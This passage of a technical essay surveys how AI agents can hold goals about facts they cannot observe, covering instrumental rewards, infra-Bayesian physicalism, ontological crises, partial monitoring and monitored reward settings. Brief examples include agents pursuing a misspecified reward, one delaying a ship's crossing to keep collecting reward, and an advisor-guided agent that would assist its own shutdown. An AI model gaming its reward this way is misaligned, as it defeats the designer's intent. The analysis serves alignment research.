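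In practice, predictions for a few tests are enough to determine the rest. Littman and colleagues give the example of a row of five positions. The action "float" moves the system one place left or right at random and always shows 0. The action "reset" jumps to the right-hand end and shows 1 only if the system was already there. After a reset, the probability that another reset would show 1 is 1, and after successive floats it is 0.5, 0.5, 0.375, 0.375 and so on. The probability that a reset would show 1 now and the probability that it would do so after one more float together determine all the other predictions.

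Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, go further and identify the system with an infinite table of predictions, with a row for every history and a column for every test. Each row is what Kosoy calls an instrumental state. The paper also shows that this description is more general than hidden-state models, since a few predictions are enough to describe some systems that no hidden-state model with finitely many states can describe.

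If a state consists only of predictions, an agent can value only those predictions. Littman and colleagues studied how to predict a system and left out rewards. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) shows that some rewards on hidden states cannot be reproduced from the predictions. For each test, Baisero and Amato list its probability from every hidden state. A linear function of the predictions can reproduce a reward if and only if, for every action, the list of rewards across hidden states is a weighted sum of these lists. This is the finite version of Kosoy's requirement that the reward be an affine function of the instrumental state.

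The requirement fails in a delivery task. An agent moves along a corridor of five cells, picks up an item at the left end and drops it at the right end. It gets a reward of 1 each time it picks up or drops an item, and it can carry only one at a time. It observes whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between, but not whether it is carrying an item. The task has ten hidden states, one for each combination of cell and load, but only five instrumental states, because the load doesn't affect future observations.

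A reward based on predictions therefore can't distinguish between arriving at the left end empty-handed, which should earn 1, and standing there with an item, which should earn 0. The best linear approximation gives ½ for both, and does the same at the other end. Under this approximate reward, the agent does best by going to one end and staying there. When Baisero and Amato tested this policy on the true task, its average return was 0.6, compared with 4.5 for the best policy and 1.2 for moving at random.

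They checked 63 problems, nearly all from a standard collection, and found that 8 had rewards of this kind. They could solve six of these, and in five of the six the policy based on approximate rewards did worse than the best policy. They fix this by adding expected future rewards to the predictions that make up a state, without letting the agent observe the rewards. This works for every finite hidden-state model, but a state then no longer consists only of predictions of what the agent would observe.

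So an agent's goal can depend on more than its predictions, even when those predictions cover everything it needs to know about what it will observe. Kosoy herself later used a richer kind of hypothesis. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, agents form hypotheses about physical states and about which computations the universe runs.

### Rewards that also depend on the past

The agent in the corridor can usually tell whether it is carrying an item by remembering which end it visited last, even though no future test would reveal this. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* allows for goals that depend on such facts by using what Kosoy calls semi-instrumental reward functions. They have the form R(h, μ), where *h* is the history so far and μ is the current instrumental state, and they must be continuous and affine in μ. By Theorem 1, there is then an experiment for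 each history that estimates the reward, though an agent that forgets its history may never be able to estimate the reward again.

In the corridor, a semi-instrumental reward can give 1 when the agent reaches one end if the last end it visited was the other. Only the first delivery causes a problem. The agent may start in the middle of the corridor without knowing whether it is carrying an item, and neither its memory nor any later observation or experiment can determine whether its first arrival at an end deserved a reward.

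A semi-instrumental reward can ignore μ and depend only on the agent's history, so Dewey's construction, which rewards only histories that follow a chosen rule, can again make any policy optimal. Kosoy concludes that semi-instrumental rewards can't distinguish intelligent from unintelligent behavior without further assumptions. She thinks purely instrumental rewards are arguably a better model of goal-directed behavior because they depend only on the state of the environment.

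She is right to say only that being optimal for an instrumental reward "seems like a stronger condition", because a constant reward is instrumental and makes every policy optimal. A better question is which policies can be the only optimal one. At the coin machine, neither an instrumental reward nor an observation-based utility can make always calling heads the only optimal policy. But if the machine kept a log of the agent's calls that the agent could read, an instrumental reward could favor a log full of heads, and always calling heads would then be the only optimal policy. The restriction therefore rules out less when more of the agent's behavior leaves a trace in its environment.

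### What the agent cannot check after its death

Alice could check on the people she helps while she is alive, but not on the people helped by money she leaves to the charity in her will. Other people could still observe the result, but Kosoy's definition requires an experiment that the agent itself could carry out.

Her formal agents exchange actions and observations forever, so they cannot die. The simplest way to add death is with a special observation that the agent always receives after death and never before. All deaths then lead to the same instrumental state, in which every action produces that observation forever. An instrumental reward function must give this state a fixed value, whatever happens in the world afterwards.

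Kosoy illustrates the problem with a bodyguard robot whose main goal is to keep a certain person alive. If assassins shoot at the person, the robot's best plan may be to block the bullets with its body, even if this destroys it.

Suppose the person has a 30 percent chance of surviving if the robot stays out of the way. An armored robot that steps in front is certain to save the person. An unarmored one doesn't slow the bullets, so the person's chance stays at 30 percent. Stepping in destroys the robot either way. The robot's reward is the person's chance of survival if the robot survives to check, and the fixed value *d* if it is destroyed.

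| Robot's choice | Person's chance of survival | Robot's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of the way | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Step in with armor | 1 | *d* |
| Step in without armor | 0.3 | *d* |

The robot should step in only if it has armor. But it compares *d* with 0.3 whether or not it has armor, so it makes the same choice either way. If *d* is above 0.3, it sacrifices itself even when this achieves nothing, and if *d* is below 0.3, it stays out of the way even when it could have saved the person.

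A semi-instrumental reward would help a little, because the value of death could then depend on the history, so a death after observations of sound armor could be worth 1. But the designer would have to decide in advance what the robot should conclude about the armor from every possible history, and the robot could not correct these conclusions by learning more about bullets. This mixes beliefs with goals, which also made it awkward to rewrite a goal about sealed tickets as a goal about histories.

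One of several repairs Kosoy considers is to treat the dead agent as a "ghost" that goes on receiving observations of the real world but can't affect it. The robot would then see whether the person survived, and its reward could depend on this. She suggests that an agent that prefers simple hypotheses might come to believe something like this on its own. For example, an AI that watches a room through a camera could imagine the video continuing after its shutdown. But she thinks the idea is very fragile and doubts that it would lead to reasonable behavior.

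Kosoy's more promising repair uses an advisor. In delegative reinforcement learning, an agent can hand decisions to an outside advisor and so avoid the irreversible mistakes that the advisor knows about. Kosoy would divide the hidden states into living and dead ones. While the agent is alive, its reward would depend only on its instrumental state, and it would need a safe experiment for estimating that reward. Once it is dead, its actions would have no effect and it could not come back, but its reward could depend on anything. The agent would rely on the advisor to know when a sacrifice was worthwhile. She thinks it plausible that such an agent could provably learn to act well, but leaves the proof to future work.

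One consequence is that if the advisor would act to shut the agent down, the agent would help. Kosoy also speculates that human self-sacrifice may work similarly, with society as the advisor. This could explain why individuals, such as bodyguards, give their lives for others, but not why humanity would ever sacrifice itself. The difference makes sense if advice about death has to come from survivors who have seen what happens afterward, because human extinction would leave no survivors.

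The remaining repair is to drop the requirement that an experiment could reveal the reward. A model could then contain many dead states that all produce the same special observation but have different rewards, depending on whether the person lived. The bodyguard would choose correctly if its beliefs about armor and bullets were right. Kosoy says this handles death easily but has a serious drawback, because nothing would guarantee that the agent could learn to act well. It would also remove her grounds for excluding the Flying Spaghetti Monster.

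## Valuing facts that no experiment could reveal

Kosoy excludes any goal that the agent could not test by experiment. The most permissive of the four views allows such goals, and the best-known argument for that view is about a spaceship.

### The ship beyond the horizon

The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so a ship that leaves Earth today could reach places from which no signal can ever return. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines sending a ship toward a distant supercluster at nearly the speed of light. By the time its passengers set up a colony, they can no longer send a message home. He asks whether the launch is worth the effort for the sake of the people who will live happily there, or whether the ship stops existing on the way.

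Few people would say that the ship stops existing when it crosses the horizon. But from then on, whatever the launcher does, the probabilities of what they will see are the same whether the colony thrives or starves, so a purely instrumental reward must value both outcomes equally from that point.

Yudkowsky's argument starts with belief. Suppose someone sends a photon into the void between superclusters, and it eventually passes beyond the reach of anyone on Earth. The well-tested laws of physics imply that the photon goes on existing, and it would take an extra law to make it disappear at that point. Anyone who accepts the tested laws should therefore believe that the photon still exists. Yudkowsky calls this belief in the "implied invisible". Believing without evidence that this particular photon hit a speck of dust would be belief in the "additional invisible".

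The extra law also makes a model of the universe longer, which counts against it under a prior like AIXI's. Extra galaxies don't make the model longer, because a program that contains the laws for one galaxy needs more memory to run a billion of them, but no new laws. A reader objected that the program must also include the positions of all the particles. Yudkowsky counts this data toward the model's length only if the model's predictions depend on the exact positions.

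If an agent can assign a probability to a colony thriving, it can also value that outcome, because the probability can go into the formula for state-based utility like any other.

Another reader, commenting under the essay, imagines a machine that tortures a person inside a sealed box for 50 years and then destroys all the evidence. He gives this a strongly negative value even though nobody will ever observe it. He adds that we can't interact with our future selves either, since every decision is about a future we can only predict. This is true when we choose, but a future self can find out that the prediction was wrong and choose better next time, while nobody can learn from the colony in this way.

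### Unexperienced and undetectable

Two older cases from philosophy seem to support the same view. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines a machine that gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank and believe everything is real. He thinks we have reasons to refuse the machine, because we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who describes her ambitions. He comes to want her to succeed, although he knows they will never meet again.

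Both cases show that people value things they don't experience, but Kosoy's theory already allows for that. An experiment would reveal the fact in question in each case. Parfit could look the stranger up. Nozick's customers leave the tank every two years to choose their next experiences, so they could find out where they have been.

If an experience machine never let anyone out, no action taken inside it could distinguish it from an ordinary life with the same experiences. A purely instrumental reward would therefore have to assign the two equal value. Anyone who would still prefer the ordinary life values something they cannot detect.

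Even then, somebody else could check, since people outside the tank can see who is in it and the colonists know whether they are happy. Our intuitions are weaker when nobody could ever know. Yudkowsky's later essay *The Fabric of Real Things* gives the example of a claim that particles in the center of the Sun briefly formed a chocolate cake in 2003. He considers the claim meaningful and false, although we could never test it. But few people would give up anything to make it true. The examples of the ship and the sealed box are more persuasive because they contain people, so they support caring about other people's experiences more than caring about undetectable facts in general.

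### Preferences about how programs run

An agent that cares about the colonists needs a utility function that takes something other than its own history as input. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposes one whose inputs are whole worlds, written as programs. The approach later became known as updateless decision theory.

The agent is an algorithm S. It receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. Its designer gives it a list of programs P₁, P₂, …, each of which describes a world the agent might be in. Some of these programs call S as a subroutine, and those calls are the agent's decisions. A program's execution history, Eᵢ, records everything that happens when the program runs. S chooses the output Y with the highest value of

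Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) · U(E₁, E₂, …)

where P_Y gives the probability of each combination of execution histories if S returns Y on input X. In simple cases, the designer can specify *U* by giving each program a weight and each execution history a utility.

Two programs, Keep and Delete, can represent the ship example. They follow the same laws, except that Delete erases anything that crosses the horizon. If S decides to launch, the execution history of Keep includes the lives of the colonists, and *U* can count them. S does not need to receive this information from either program.

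S can still learn from evidence, even though it doesn't update the weights. In one of Dai's examples, S predicts the color of balls drawn from an urn that holds five red and five white ones. Its answer after seeing a single red ball matters only in the runs where the first ball was red. The next ball is red in 4/9 of those runs, so S should answer 4/9, which is also the answer Bayes' rule gives. But Keep and Delete always call S with the same inputs, so no input can affect the balance between them.

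An agent can have such preferences even about worlds it knows it isn't in. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, an agent has $100 and sees the result of a fair coin toss. After heads, it may hand over the $100. After tails, it receives $10,000 if a reliable predictor expects that it would have paid after heads. With a perfect predictor, an agent that pays ends up with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while one that refuses always has $100. Dai's agent pays after seeing heads because it still counts the money it would have received after tails.

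All this requires a lot of work from the designer. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011), a more formal statement of the theory, lists what the designer must specify, including the set of execution histories each program might produce. Dai says translating our preferences about the physical universe into preferences about such programs is a major open problem. This is a version of the problem of matching a description to a model's variables, because a program that tracks particles has no variable labeled "happy colonists".

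### Preferences about what the universe computes

Kosoy and Appel attach value to computations instead of physical states. On this view, the colonists matter because the universe runs the computations that make up their minds. If physicists discovered that atoms are not fundamental, the same computations would still be running.

The formal theory starts from a finite list of programs. A "computational universe" assigns a result to every program on the list, and most of these assignments are wrong. Each physical history is compatible with some set α of computational universes. If every member of α gives the same result for a program, the physical world runs that program.

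*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates this with the program that multiplies 7 by 9. If α contains one computational universe where the answer is 16 and another where it is 42, nothing in the physical world can depend on the answer, so nobody has ever worked it out on a calculator or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

The agent has a loss function, which works like a utility function except that lower numbers are better. Its inputs are α and the true computational universe. The agent estimates α with a "bridge transform", which converts the agent's beliefs about programs and physics into beliefs about which programs the world runs.

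Suppose a program returns 0 or 1, and the agent doesn't know which. A lamp lights with probability 0.9 if the result is 1 and with probability 0.3 if it is 0. Whatever the program returns, the lamp has at least a 0.3 probability of being lit and at least a 0.1 probability of being dark. These add up to an overlap of 0.4, in which the lamp behaves the same way for either result. The agent can therefore give at most 0.4 probability to the world not running the program. If the lamp had the same probability of lighting in both cases, this limit would be 1.

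The same approach can define a goal about physical things. To build an agent that values diamonds, a designer would choose a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a meaning. The agent would count a possible history as real if the universe runs the computation that simulates it. Kosoy and Appel note that a definition of "diamond" based on everyday properties and one based on molecular structure might pick out the same things in our universe but different things in others. They think there is no single right choice, and they leave open what to do if the chosen theory of physics is random.

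All hypotheses about physics lead to beliefs about the same list of programs, so a loss function of this kind applies to every hypothesis. When a reader asked how this solves the problem of choosing an ontology, Kosoy replied that the theory simply posits computations as the correct ontology. A person who thinks a simulated colony is worth less than one of flesh and blood would reject this substantial philosophical commitment, because under the theory what a computation runs on matters only if it affects which other computations run.

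### Why an extra world could never be bad

In the original theory, the loss can never increase when the universe runs more programs and their results stay the same. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle, and it follows from two features of the theory.

The bridge transform can establish that the world runs a program, but never that it doesn't. Kosoy and Appel wanted this because a closer look at the world might always reveal small details that depend on further programs. The agent is "infra-Bayesian", meaning it considers a set of probability distributions and prepares for the worst one. It therefore acts as though a program is running whenever that is possible and would be worse.

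Kosoy gives the example of an agent with only two possible experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Suppose the red room is painful, the green room is pleasant, and a designer assigns the losses in the middle column below. For each case, the agent acts on the largest loss among all the cases in which at least the same experiences occur.

| Experiences that occur | Loss the designer wrote | Loss the agent acts on |
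|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red only | 1 | 1 |
| Green only | 0 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The designer thought having no experience was better than being in pain, but the agent is indifferent between the two. It also assigns no penalty to adding the red room to the green one.

This is a serious problem for a theory meant to capture concern for unseen people. If the torturer's sealed box is bad, it should be better for its victim never to have existed than to suffer for 50 years. No loss function in the original theory can express that preference. The theory also implies that destroying the universe is always the worst outcome, and that creating another world cut off from ours can never be bad overall.

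Kosoy and Appel offer four responses, in rough order of plausibility:

- Humans may not be perfect physicalists, so the principle need not apply to them.
- Something may be wrong with the theory.
- An agent can never be certain that death is the end, so it could rank death above the worst outcome because it expects some kind of afterlife.
- We could accept the strange consequences.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction by replacing the bridge transform with a "conservative" one, which starts from only the possibilities where the world runs no more programs than the agent's beliefs require. The agent can then conclude that a program is not running, and its loss function can treat an extra world as bad. The paper credits Kosoy with the mathematics.

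The repair has a drawback. Suppose there is one physical state and one program with two possible results, and the agent knows nothing about how they are connected. Under the conservative transform, the agent is confident that nothing physical depends on the program. If it then becomes certain of the result, the transform implies that the world does run the program. So narrowing its beliefs leads the agent to a possibility it had ruled out. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar repair in 2021 and expected this feature to interfere with learning. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes the missing connection to learning theory as the biggest remaining hole, so we don't yet know how serious this drawback is.

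### Goals that evidence cannot correct

An agent that cares about the colony has to estimate the chance that the ship still exists. Suppose the program Delete is ten bits longer than Keep, so it gets 1/1024 of Keep's weight and the ship has about a 0.999 chance of surviving the crossing. If a colony adds 1,000 to the agent's utility and launching subtracts 10, the agent should launch. A second agent writes its programs in a language where Delete is ten bits shorter than Keep, so it gives the ship about a 0.001 chance. It expects to gain only about 1 from the colony, so it doesn't launch. The two agents could share all their observations for as long as they exist and never have a reason to agree.

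Yudkowsky would reply that the first agent's belief follows from laws that have passed many tests, so it isn't a separate guess about invisible things. This reply works against rival laws that predict different observations, but Delete has passed all the same tests as Keep. Yudkowsky first thought his belief in the photon came down to a prior that favors simplicity. He then decided this wasn't quite right, since he assigns probability to the laws and not directly to the photon. But only a preference for simpler laws can favor Keep, which lacks the extra clause, over Delete.

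A defender can rightly point out that every agent, including AIXI, relies on such a preference, and that giving Delete much weight would be unreasonable. But an agent that gave it much weight by mistake would never discover the mistake.

Undetectable stakes can also be arbitrarily large. Yudkowsky describes demons who will torture an astronomical number of victims, somewhere we can't check, if anyone ever says the word "Niblick". Even if the probability of this is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, enough victims would give us a reason never to say the word. He mentions this as an exotic exception to his principle. One remedy is to limit utility to a range such as 0 to 1, so that a threat with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ can change expected utility by at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The drawback is that beyond some point, additional victims hardly matter.

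### Valuing the ship before it crosses

Kosoy's theory can account for part of the ship case. As one reader of Yudkowsky's essay observes, the launcher's present actions can affect the future colony. The launcher can also inspect the ship, at least in principle, until it crosses the horizon, so an instrumental reward could depend on the ship's condition until then.

Suppose a ship with a sound hull has a 90 percent chance of founding a colony and a ship with a leaky hull has a 20 percent chance. The experiment is to inspect the hull and give a reward of 0.9 if it is sound or 0.2 if it leaks. An agent with this reward would build the sound ship, just as an agent that cared about the colonists would. Nothing the agent does after the crossing can affect the colony, so the reward can cover every decision that matters.

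If the agent collects the reward at every step, it has a reason to delay the crossing, because it loses the reward once the ship is gone. A semi-instrumental reward, which can also depend on the agent's history, would avoid this delay by continuing to count a ship that the agent remembers as sound.

The figures 0.9 and 0.2 also build the designer's beliefs about the voyage into the goal. If the agent later learned that crops fail in ships of this design, its beliefs would change but its reward would not, unless the designer had foreseen this and added a crop test to the experiment. The bodyguard robot had the same problem with its armor. If Delete were true, the agent would still be rewarded for launching sound ships that all vanish. The substitute goal leads to the right decisions only as long as the designer's beliefs about what happens beyond the horizon are correct.

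### Carrying a goal into a new model

An agent whose goal is about the states of one model runs into difficulty when it adopts another. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model without atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything.

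De Blanc proposes to match each state of the new model to one or more states of the old one. Let φ be the table of odds for this match, and let ψ be a second table that matches old states to new ones. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it matches:

U_new(s) = Σₜ φ(t | s) · U_old(t)

He judges a match by how well each model can stand in for the other. He takes a state in the new model, translates it into the old model with φ, uses the old model to predict the result of an action, and translates the prediction back with ψ. The result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and translated states should produce observations similar to those of the original states.

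De Blanc measures the mismatch between two sets of probabilities by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p · log(p/q), where *p* is the model's own probability for an outcome and *q* is the probability obtained by translation. The divergence is zero if the two sets agree. A computer adjusts φ and ψ to make the total as small as possible. The method approximates bisimulation, which requires a perfect match.

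De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best match his program found in ten runs, with the odds rounded. The last column shows what would happen to a different goal, standing on the third square from the left.

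| Square in the new corridor | Matching square in the old one | New value of "right-hand end" | New value of "third square" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal odds | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over as one would hope, but the match between the models is still imperfect in the middle of the corridor. If the agent moves right from the new square 3, it reaches the new square 4. In the old model, the same move starts on square 2 or 3 and ends on square 3 or 4. Translating this back gives the new square 4 a probability of only about 0.36, which adds log(1/0.36), or about 1.02, to the total mismatch. When translated into the old model and back, the new square 3 returns to itself only 28 percent of the time, although de Blanc says that this round trip nearly recovers the original state.

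The other goal shows a deeper problem. In the old corridor, the third square from the left was also the square next to the right-hand end. The method gives the new square 4 the full value and the new square 3 half, but a designer who had counted from the left would have wanted the reverse. Nothing in the old model could have settled which description the designer meant.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also has a more basic limitation for goals about undetectable facts, because he requires the match to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on how anyone labels their states. In the example of the lottery ticket that burned before the agent first acted, a model may contain one state in which the ticket was a winner and another in which it was a loser, but the two states produce the same observations and change in the same way. A match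 that swaps them scores as well as one that doesn't, so the method can't preserve a goal about the ticket even when the new model is an exact copy of the old one.

### Goals that need no translation

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* avoids this kind of crisis because a reward defined on instrumental states already applies to any model the agent might adopt.

In the corridor, the experiment for the original goal could be to move left and then right, and score 1 if the agent then sees the right-hand end. This gives 1 at the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, whether the corridor has four squares or five. To express the goal about the third square, the designer has to choose between two experiments:

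1. Move left twice, and score 1 if the left end appears for the first time after the second move.
2. Move left, right and right again, and score 1 if the right end appears for the first time after the third move.

Both experiments pick out the third square in the old corridor. In the new one, the first picks out square 3 and the second square 4. The agent's goal remains well defined when it discovers the fifth square, because the designer has already decided what the goal means.

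Kosoy's problem of extending a reward from one familiar model to all the others remains open. Besides the extension with the shortest program, she considers the one that varies least between instrumental states, but there is usually more than one such extension. She also doubts that de Blanc's method would produce an instrumental reward, because it doesn't guarantee that a mixture of states gets the average of their rewards. The corridor example doesn't test whether the method meets this condition, because each square has an experiment that singles it out, so no square is a mixture of the others.

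Kosoy's approach doesn't help someone who cares about the burned ticket, because the winning and losing states have the same instrumental state. Her later theory with Appel can give such differences a value if they affect what the universe computes.

### Utility on events instead of worlds

Dai's execution histories are complete descriptions of a world. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues that utility doesn't need such descriptions. He rejects what he calls "reductive utility", the view that an agent's preferences come from a function that scores complete worlds. On his account, an agent assigns utility to events it can conceive, such as "the colonists are happy". He regards this view as close to standard expected utility theory.

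The mathematics comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In their theory, every event has both a probability and a utility. If A and B can't both happen, then

U(A or B) = [P(A) · U(A) + P(B) · U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it launches the ship and the colony thrives, and a 10 percent chance that it launches the ship and the colony fails. If thriving has a utility of 1 and failing has a utility of 0, launching has a utility of 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The agent can calculate this without describing the colony atom by atom.

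This also makes a change of model less disruptive. Suppose the agent learns that a thriving colony could take two equally likely forms, one whose colonists have human bodies and one whose colonists run as software. If the agent still gives a thriving colony a utility of 1, the utilities of the two forms must average 1. They could be 1 and 1, or 1.5 and 0.5. The old goal therefore limits the new one, but the agent has to work out the rest.

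A defender of reductive utility can reply that a utility function on complete worlds also gives every event a utility, by averaging over the worlds in which the event happens. But such a function may be impossible to compute. For example, an agent can understand what it means for a lamp to light eventually, and prefer that it does, even though a program reading through an endless world step by step could never report that the lamp stays dark forever. Kosoy's continuity condition excludes this goal.

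Under Demski's proposal, an agent can value an undetectable fact as long as it has a concept of it. The colonists' happiness is therefore a legitimate goal, but so is the well-being of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The difference is that the agent thinks the colonists are more likely to exist, since well-tested laws imply that their ship goes on existing and imply nothing about the monster.

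## Can an agent learn a goal whose reward it never sees?

An agent may have a concept of the colonists' happiness and still be unable to learn how to make them happy. This is a large part of Kosoy's case against goals about undetectable facts. Example 1 in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* is the simplest illustration.

### Two worlds with opposite rewards

The agent in Example 1 has two actions, plus and minus, and receives the same blank observation at every step. It may be in either of two worlds. In the first, plus leads to a good state worth 1 and minus leads to a bad state worth 0. In the second, the outcomes are swapped. The start state is worth ½ in both.

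No mistake is permanent, because the agent can reach either state again with a single action. But the agent can't improve with practice, because the two worlds are interaction-equivalent. No experience can change the odds between them, and the best policy for one is the worst for the other.

If the agent thinks the two worlds are equally likely, every action has an expected value of ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5 per step. An agent that knew which world it was in would get 1 per step. The difference is the agent's regret, the expected utility it loses by not knowing the true environment from the start. Kosoy averages this loss over the possible environments, weighted by their prior probabilities.

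Suppose the reward at step *n* counts with weight γⁿ, starting from *n* = 0. The expected totals are then

- for an agent that knows the truth: ½ + γ/(1 − γ)
- for an agent that does not: ½ · 1/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, these come to 99.5 and 50. The discount weights add up to 100, so dividing the difference by 100 gives a regret of about 0.5 per step. As γ approaches 1, regret per step approaches ½ in Example 1, whereas in an ordinary learning problem it approaches zero because a patient agent spends only a small share of its time learning.

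### Removing the regret without learning anything

We can replace the hidden reward with its expected value given the history, just as we rewrote Hibbard's goals about states as goals about histories. In Example 1, the expected reward is ½ after every history, so every policy keeps its expected utility of 0.5 per step, but the regret changes.

| Expected reward per step | Hidden reward | Expected reward in its place |
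|---|---|---|
| Agent that does not know which world it is in | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent that knows | 1 | 0.5 |
| Regret | 0.5 | 0 |

The better-informed agent now gains nothing from its knowledge. Kosoy explains that it knows how the true environment will respond to its actions, but has to compute the reward as if it didn't. So the regret falls to zero even though the less-informed agent has learned nothing.

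We can therefore judge the agent by its expected utility or by its regret on the hidden reward. Suppose it starts out 90 percent sure that it is in the first world. It always chooses plus and expects 0.9 a step, and no policy has higher expected utility given these beliefs. If it is actually in the second world, it gets 0 at every step and goes on expecting 0.9. Its regret on the hidden reward is 1 a step in the second world and 0.1 a step averaged over its initial beliefs, but its regret on the substitute is zero in both worlds.

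The gap in Example 1 remains even if the agent is compared only with policies that an agent with the same information could follow. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a restricted regret that makes this comparison, for cases where it might seem unfair to compare the agent with one that knows more. "Always choose plus" needs no information, so restricted regret still includes it in the comparison, and it earns 1 a step in the first world.

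### Which hidden rewards prevent learning

Example 1 resembles a problem from partial monitoring, the study of repeated decisions in which the learner receives some feedback but may not see its losses. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) describes a game in which a hidden outcome determines which of two actions has a loss of 0 and which has a loss of 1. The learner gets the same signal every time, and the paper calls this game hopeless.

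The word comes from a classification of such games by how fast regret must grow in the worst case. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) proves the classification for games with two outcomes, except for some degenerate cases, and *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) extends it to a broader family. The last column ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

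| Class | Total regret over *n* rounds | Regret per round after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | grows like n^(1/2) | 0.001 |
| Hard | grows like n^(2/3) | 0.01 |
| Hopeless | grows like n | does not shrink |

A game is hopeless if it lacks global observability. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026) defines a game as globally observable if the learner can estimate the difference between the losses of any two actions from the feedback that the actions produce, without needing to learn the losses themselves.

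This narrows Kosoy's objection. Hidden facts prevent learning only when they affect which action is best. An agent might want the ticket that burned before its first action to have been a winner. It will never know whether the ticket was a winner, but its actions can't change that, so every policy is equally good and its regret is zero. With the ship beyond the horizon, however, whether launching is better than not launching depends on whether the ship goes on existing, and the agent gets no feedback about that.

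### Paying to see the reward

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) studies a case between always seeing rewards and never seeing them. The agent sees its reward only when it accepts a fixed penalty, but rewards it doesn't look at still count toward its total.

Even in the simplest case, where the agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions with fixed average rewards, worst-case regret over n steps grows like n^(2/3) instead of the usual n^(1/2). Suppose two actions differ by Δ in average reward. The agent needs roughly 1/Δ² observations to tell which is better. If each observation subtracts 1 from its total reward and there are a million steps, the loss is greatest when Δ is about 0.01. The agent then loses about 10,000 whether it finds the better action or uses the worse one throughout. If observations didn't reduce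 its reward, the agent would lose only Δ each time it tried the worse action. The loss would then be greatest when Δ is about 0.001, and would be about 1,000.

Krueger and colleagues point out that an agent with a fixed number of steps should observe the reward only at the beginning, because waiting would give it the same information with less time to use it. Such an agent spends most of its time pursuing a reward it no longer sees.

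The hard part is deciding when to stop looking at rewards. One more look rarely changes which action seems best, so an agent that considers looks one at a time stops too early. Krueger and colleagues propose a rule that estimates how many looks it would take to change the agent's mind, then compares the total penalty for those looks with the expected loss from committing to an action now. In simulations of 10,000 steps, this rule never beat the best alternative, but it held up better when the penalty per look changed from 2 to 50. In tasks with several states, the agent can also avoid penalties by not looking at rewards it will get whatever it does, such as any reward for the opening position in chess. Krueger and colleagues caution that their experiments are not a rigorous evaluation.

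### A guarantee for rewards that an experiment can reveal

Kosoy's Theorem 2 gives a guarantee for more general ways of checking. The agent sees which state the world is in, but may not know what that state is worth. In her example, a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight can see which metal a ball is made of, but has to experiment to find out which metal is heavier.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and two further conditions:

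1. There are no traps. Starting in the worst state instead of the best costs the agent at most a fixed total amount of reward, however patient it is.
2. For each state, the agent has an experiment that estimates the reward, and the expected length of these experiments has an upper limit that holds in every environment.

The agent samples an environment from its current beliefs and follows that environment's best policy for a while. It then runs the reward experiment, updates its beliefs and samples again. Kosoy proves that, for a suitable version of this method, the regret per step goes to zero as γ approaches 1. Apart from a logarithmic factor, it shrinks at least as fast as the cube root of 1 − γ, so making the agent a thousand times more patient reduces the bound about tenfold. This matches the rate when each look at the reward carries a penalty, since a total regret of n^(2/3) over *n*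 steps is n^(−1/3) per step. The bound is looser if recovering from mistakes or running the experiments takes longer, or if the candidate reward functions are more varied.

Example 1 has no traps, so learning fails there only because no experiment reveals the reward. But the theorem doesn't yet cover most of the agents this dispute is about. Clippy can't see the state of the metal in its box, and Kosoy postponed the case of hidden states because they complicate the analysis. The bound also describes only the limit of extreme patience. Kosoy notes that a second term, which depends on how varied the possible laws of the environment are, may matter in practice.

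### Rewards that depend on a monitor

Krueger's agent can always observe its reward by accepting a penalty. A household robot that relies on its owner for rewards can't do this when the owner is out. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models this situation by adding a "monitor" to the environment, with its own states, actions and rewards, which are often negative. At every step the environment produces a reward, and the monitor gives the agent either a number or a signal that the reward is hidden. The agent's goal is to maximize all the rewards, including those it doesn't see. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) explains that this differs from a hidden-state model because the agent can see the state but may not see the reward.

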